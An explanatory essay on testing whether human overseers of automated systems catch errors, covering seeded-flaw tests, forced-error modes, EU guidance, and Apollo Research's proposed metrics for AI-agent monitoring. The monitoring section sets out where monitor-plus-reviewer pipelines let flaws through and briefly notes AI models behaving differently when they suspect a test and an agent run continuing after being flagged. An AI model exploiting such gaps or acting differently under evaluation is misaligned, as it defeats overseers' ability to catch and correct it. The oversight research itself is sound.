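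The employer should also test what people can do without their usual tools. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation's staff work alongside an automated checker. With the best checker, staff and software together catch 99.3 percent of errors. But the organisation then has little reason to keep its staff in practice, and when the checker first fails, they catch only 21.5 percent. The nearest real-world evidence that Gan and Gan cite is an observational study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of procedures, down from 28.4 percent. The doctors may have lost skill, but the patients or the doctors' effort may also have changed.

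### Testing the people behind AI monitors

At AI companies, software monitors most of what AI agents do and people review very little of it. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research proposed in November 2026 that these companies report two measures of how well this oversight works. They want a US government centre for AI standards to work out the details.

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring detection by the share of seeded flaws that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. A company might, for example, plant a code change that contains a hidden way into its systems. They cite two American precedents, TIP at airports and the testing of medical laboratories, which must analyse samples whose correct results the regulator knows but the laboratory does not. Apollo has already planted failures in records of AI agents' work to test automatic monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI.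 Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate the work of its human reviewers, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work.

A single figure for the whole process would say little about the people in it. If people see only what the software passes on,

share of flaws that get through = 1 − (m × e × h)

where m is the share that the monitors flag, e is the share of those that reach a person, and h is the share of those that the person catches. With values of 90, 50 and 80 percent, 64 percent of the flaws get through. Even perfect reviewers would reduce that only to 55 percent. Companies should therefore publish each part as well as the total. They should also publish false alarms, since otherwise a company could improve its result by flagging far more harmless activity.

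The test must not overwhelm the reviewers. People at Anthropic read about 50 transcripts a week, so adding 50 seeded flaws in one week would double their work and show them an unusually large number of problems. Two a week would make up about 4 percent of what they read, but collecting 50 results would take almost six months. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests probably overstate real detection, because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

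Their other measure is the time from an AI agent's action until people have dealt with the problem. It includes the time a monitor takes to flag the action, the time before a person starts reviewing it and the time until someone fixes it. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another two and a half hours. Nearly 90 percent of the total time therefore came after the review began. If a company published only the total, detection would look slow.

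This measure could also show when a review team is overloaded. A team that reviews 50 transcripts a week would need almost two years to clear a sudden backlog of 5,000 flags. A company would presumably assign more reviewers in an emergency, but it would have to find people able to judge the cases.

### What official guidance asks for

European authorities have recommended tests of this kind but disagree about where to run them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests adding "awareness checkpoints" to an overseer's normal work, such as simulated anomalies or short questions about what the system is doing. One example it gives is threat image projection (TIP), which inserts fake threats into X-ray images of baggage. The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of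 how much people rely on the software. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. Tests with known errors could show whether police also follow incorrect recommendations.

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into their systems. In its example, software for an insulin pump deliberately proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor must notice the mistake, mark it and enter the right dose. The deployer uses the mode before launch and in training. This division of work makes sense because the causes of automation bias that Laux and Ruschemeier describe lie partly with the deployer.

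AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a planted error in a live system could cause a real one. This restriction is clearly right for insulin doses. But people in a test environment know they are being tested and probably have fewer distractions. For example, the radiologists who read the same mammograms in both settings missed far more cancers in normal work than in a special session. For decisions that can wait, such as interview invitations, planting errors in normal work and holding the affected files gives a more realistic result at little risk.

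Both documents are advisory, and neither sets a minimum hit rate or test size. A European standard on record-keeping, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, may provide more detail. AESIA described it as still under development in December 2025.

Langer and colleagues expect compliance checks to fall somewhere between checklists and practical tests. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has heard about automation bias, has had training and has a stop button. An employer could answer yes to every item even if the overseer misses half of the errors. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that, at least until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether human oversight is real. An employer buying interview software could use its contract to require a forced-error mode and the results of the provider's own tests.

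### Should the law require tests?

An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that the law should require randomised trials of human oversight. The author had run an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the software worked. The author wanted each high-risk system to undergo a trial in its pre-launch assessment, and said that a system with biases that overseers could not prevent should not be used in that form.

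Ben Green, who ran the early risk-score experiment with Yiling Chen, wrote about government algorithms in a 2021 paper that Langer and colleagues cite. He argues that rules requiring human oversight can make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable even though people can't do what the rules expect of them. He proposes that an institution should have to justify using the algorithm and present evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public should be able to review that case before the institution goes ahead.

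The burden of a trial before launch falls mainly on the provider, who can test the display and the instructions but not every customer's workload. Green's proposal puts the burden on the institution that wants to rely on its own staff. An employer whose managers have ten minutes per applicant learns little from a trial in which people had an hour, so there is a good case for testing both the product and the workplace.

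The work involved is a serious objection to these tests. Langer and colleagues warn that practical tests require people with research training, may not carry over from one setting to another and may need repeating after software updates or staff changes. Small firms would find this hardest. However, the burden depends on what the test is meant to find out. Reviewing 50 seeded interviews at ten minutes each takes a manager about eight hours, plus the time to prepare them and check the false alarms. Finding out whether a new display raises the hit rate from 70 to 80 percent takes about 290 seeded errors with each display, and more if only a few people take part. It would be reasonable to expect providers to run the larger comparisons and deployers to run short local checks.

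Critics can also object that planted errors are too unlike real ones to justify legal consequences. The airport results partly support them, since officers caught more fakes than smuggled items. A poor result is still informative, because if overseers miss 40 percent of errors that are probably easier to catch than real ones, they are unlikely to do better at work. A good result is weaker evidence, and it covers only the kinds of error tested. Even a high hit rate on realistic errors would not prove that oversight works. Gaube and colleagues judge effectiveness by whether oversight makes harm less likely and less severe, which also depends on what people do after they notice a problem.

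Staff may see hidden tests as a trap. American airport officers told the TSA that parts of their annual proficiency tests caused anxiety that affected their performance. In 2015 the agency split the tests into quarterly parts and allowed practice attempts. Officials said these changes improved pass rates, although practice may just have made the tests easier. Employers can reduce the problem by announcing the programme, explaining how they will use the results and not disciplining anyone over a few misses. A few misses are weak evidence of poor performance anyway, because 50 seeded errors are too few to show reliably which of two managers is better.

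A poor result may also come from bad design, inadequate training or pressure from the organisation, and the EDPS warns against blaming operators for such failures. If most managers miss the same seeded error, the employer should first check whether they could have detected it from what was on the screen.
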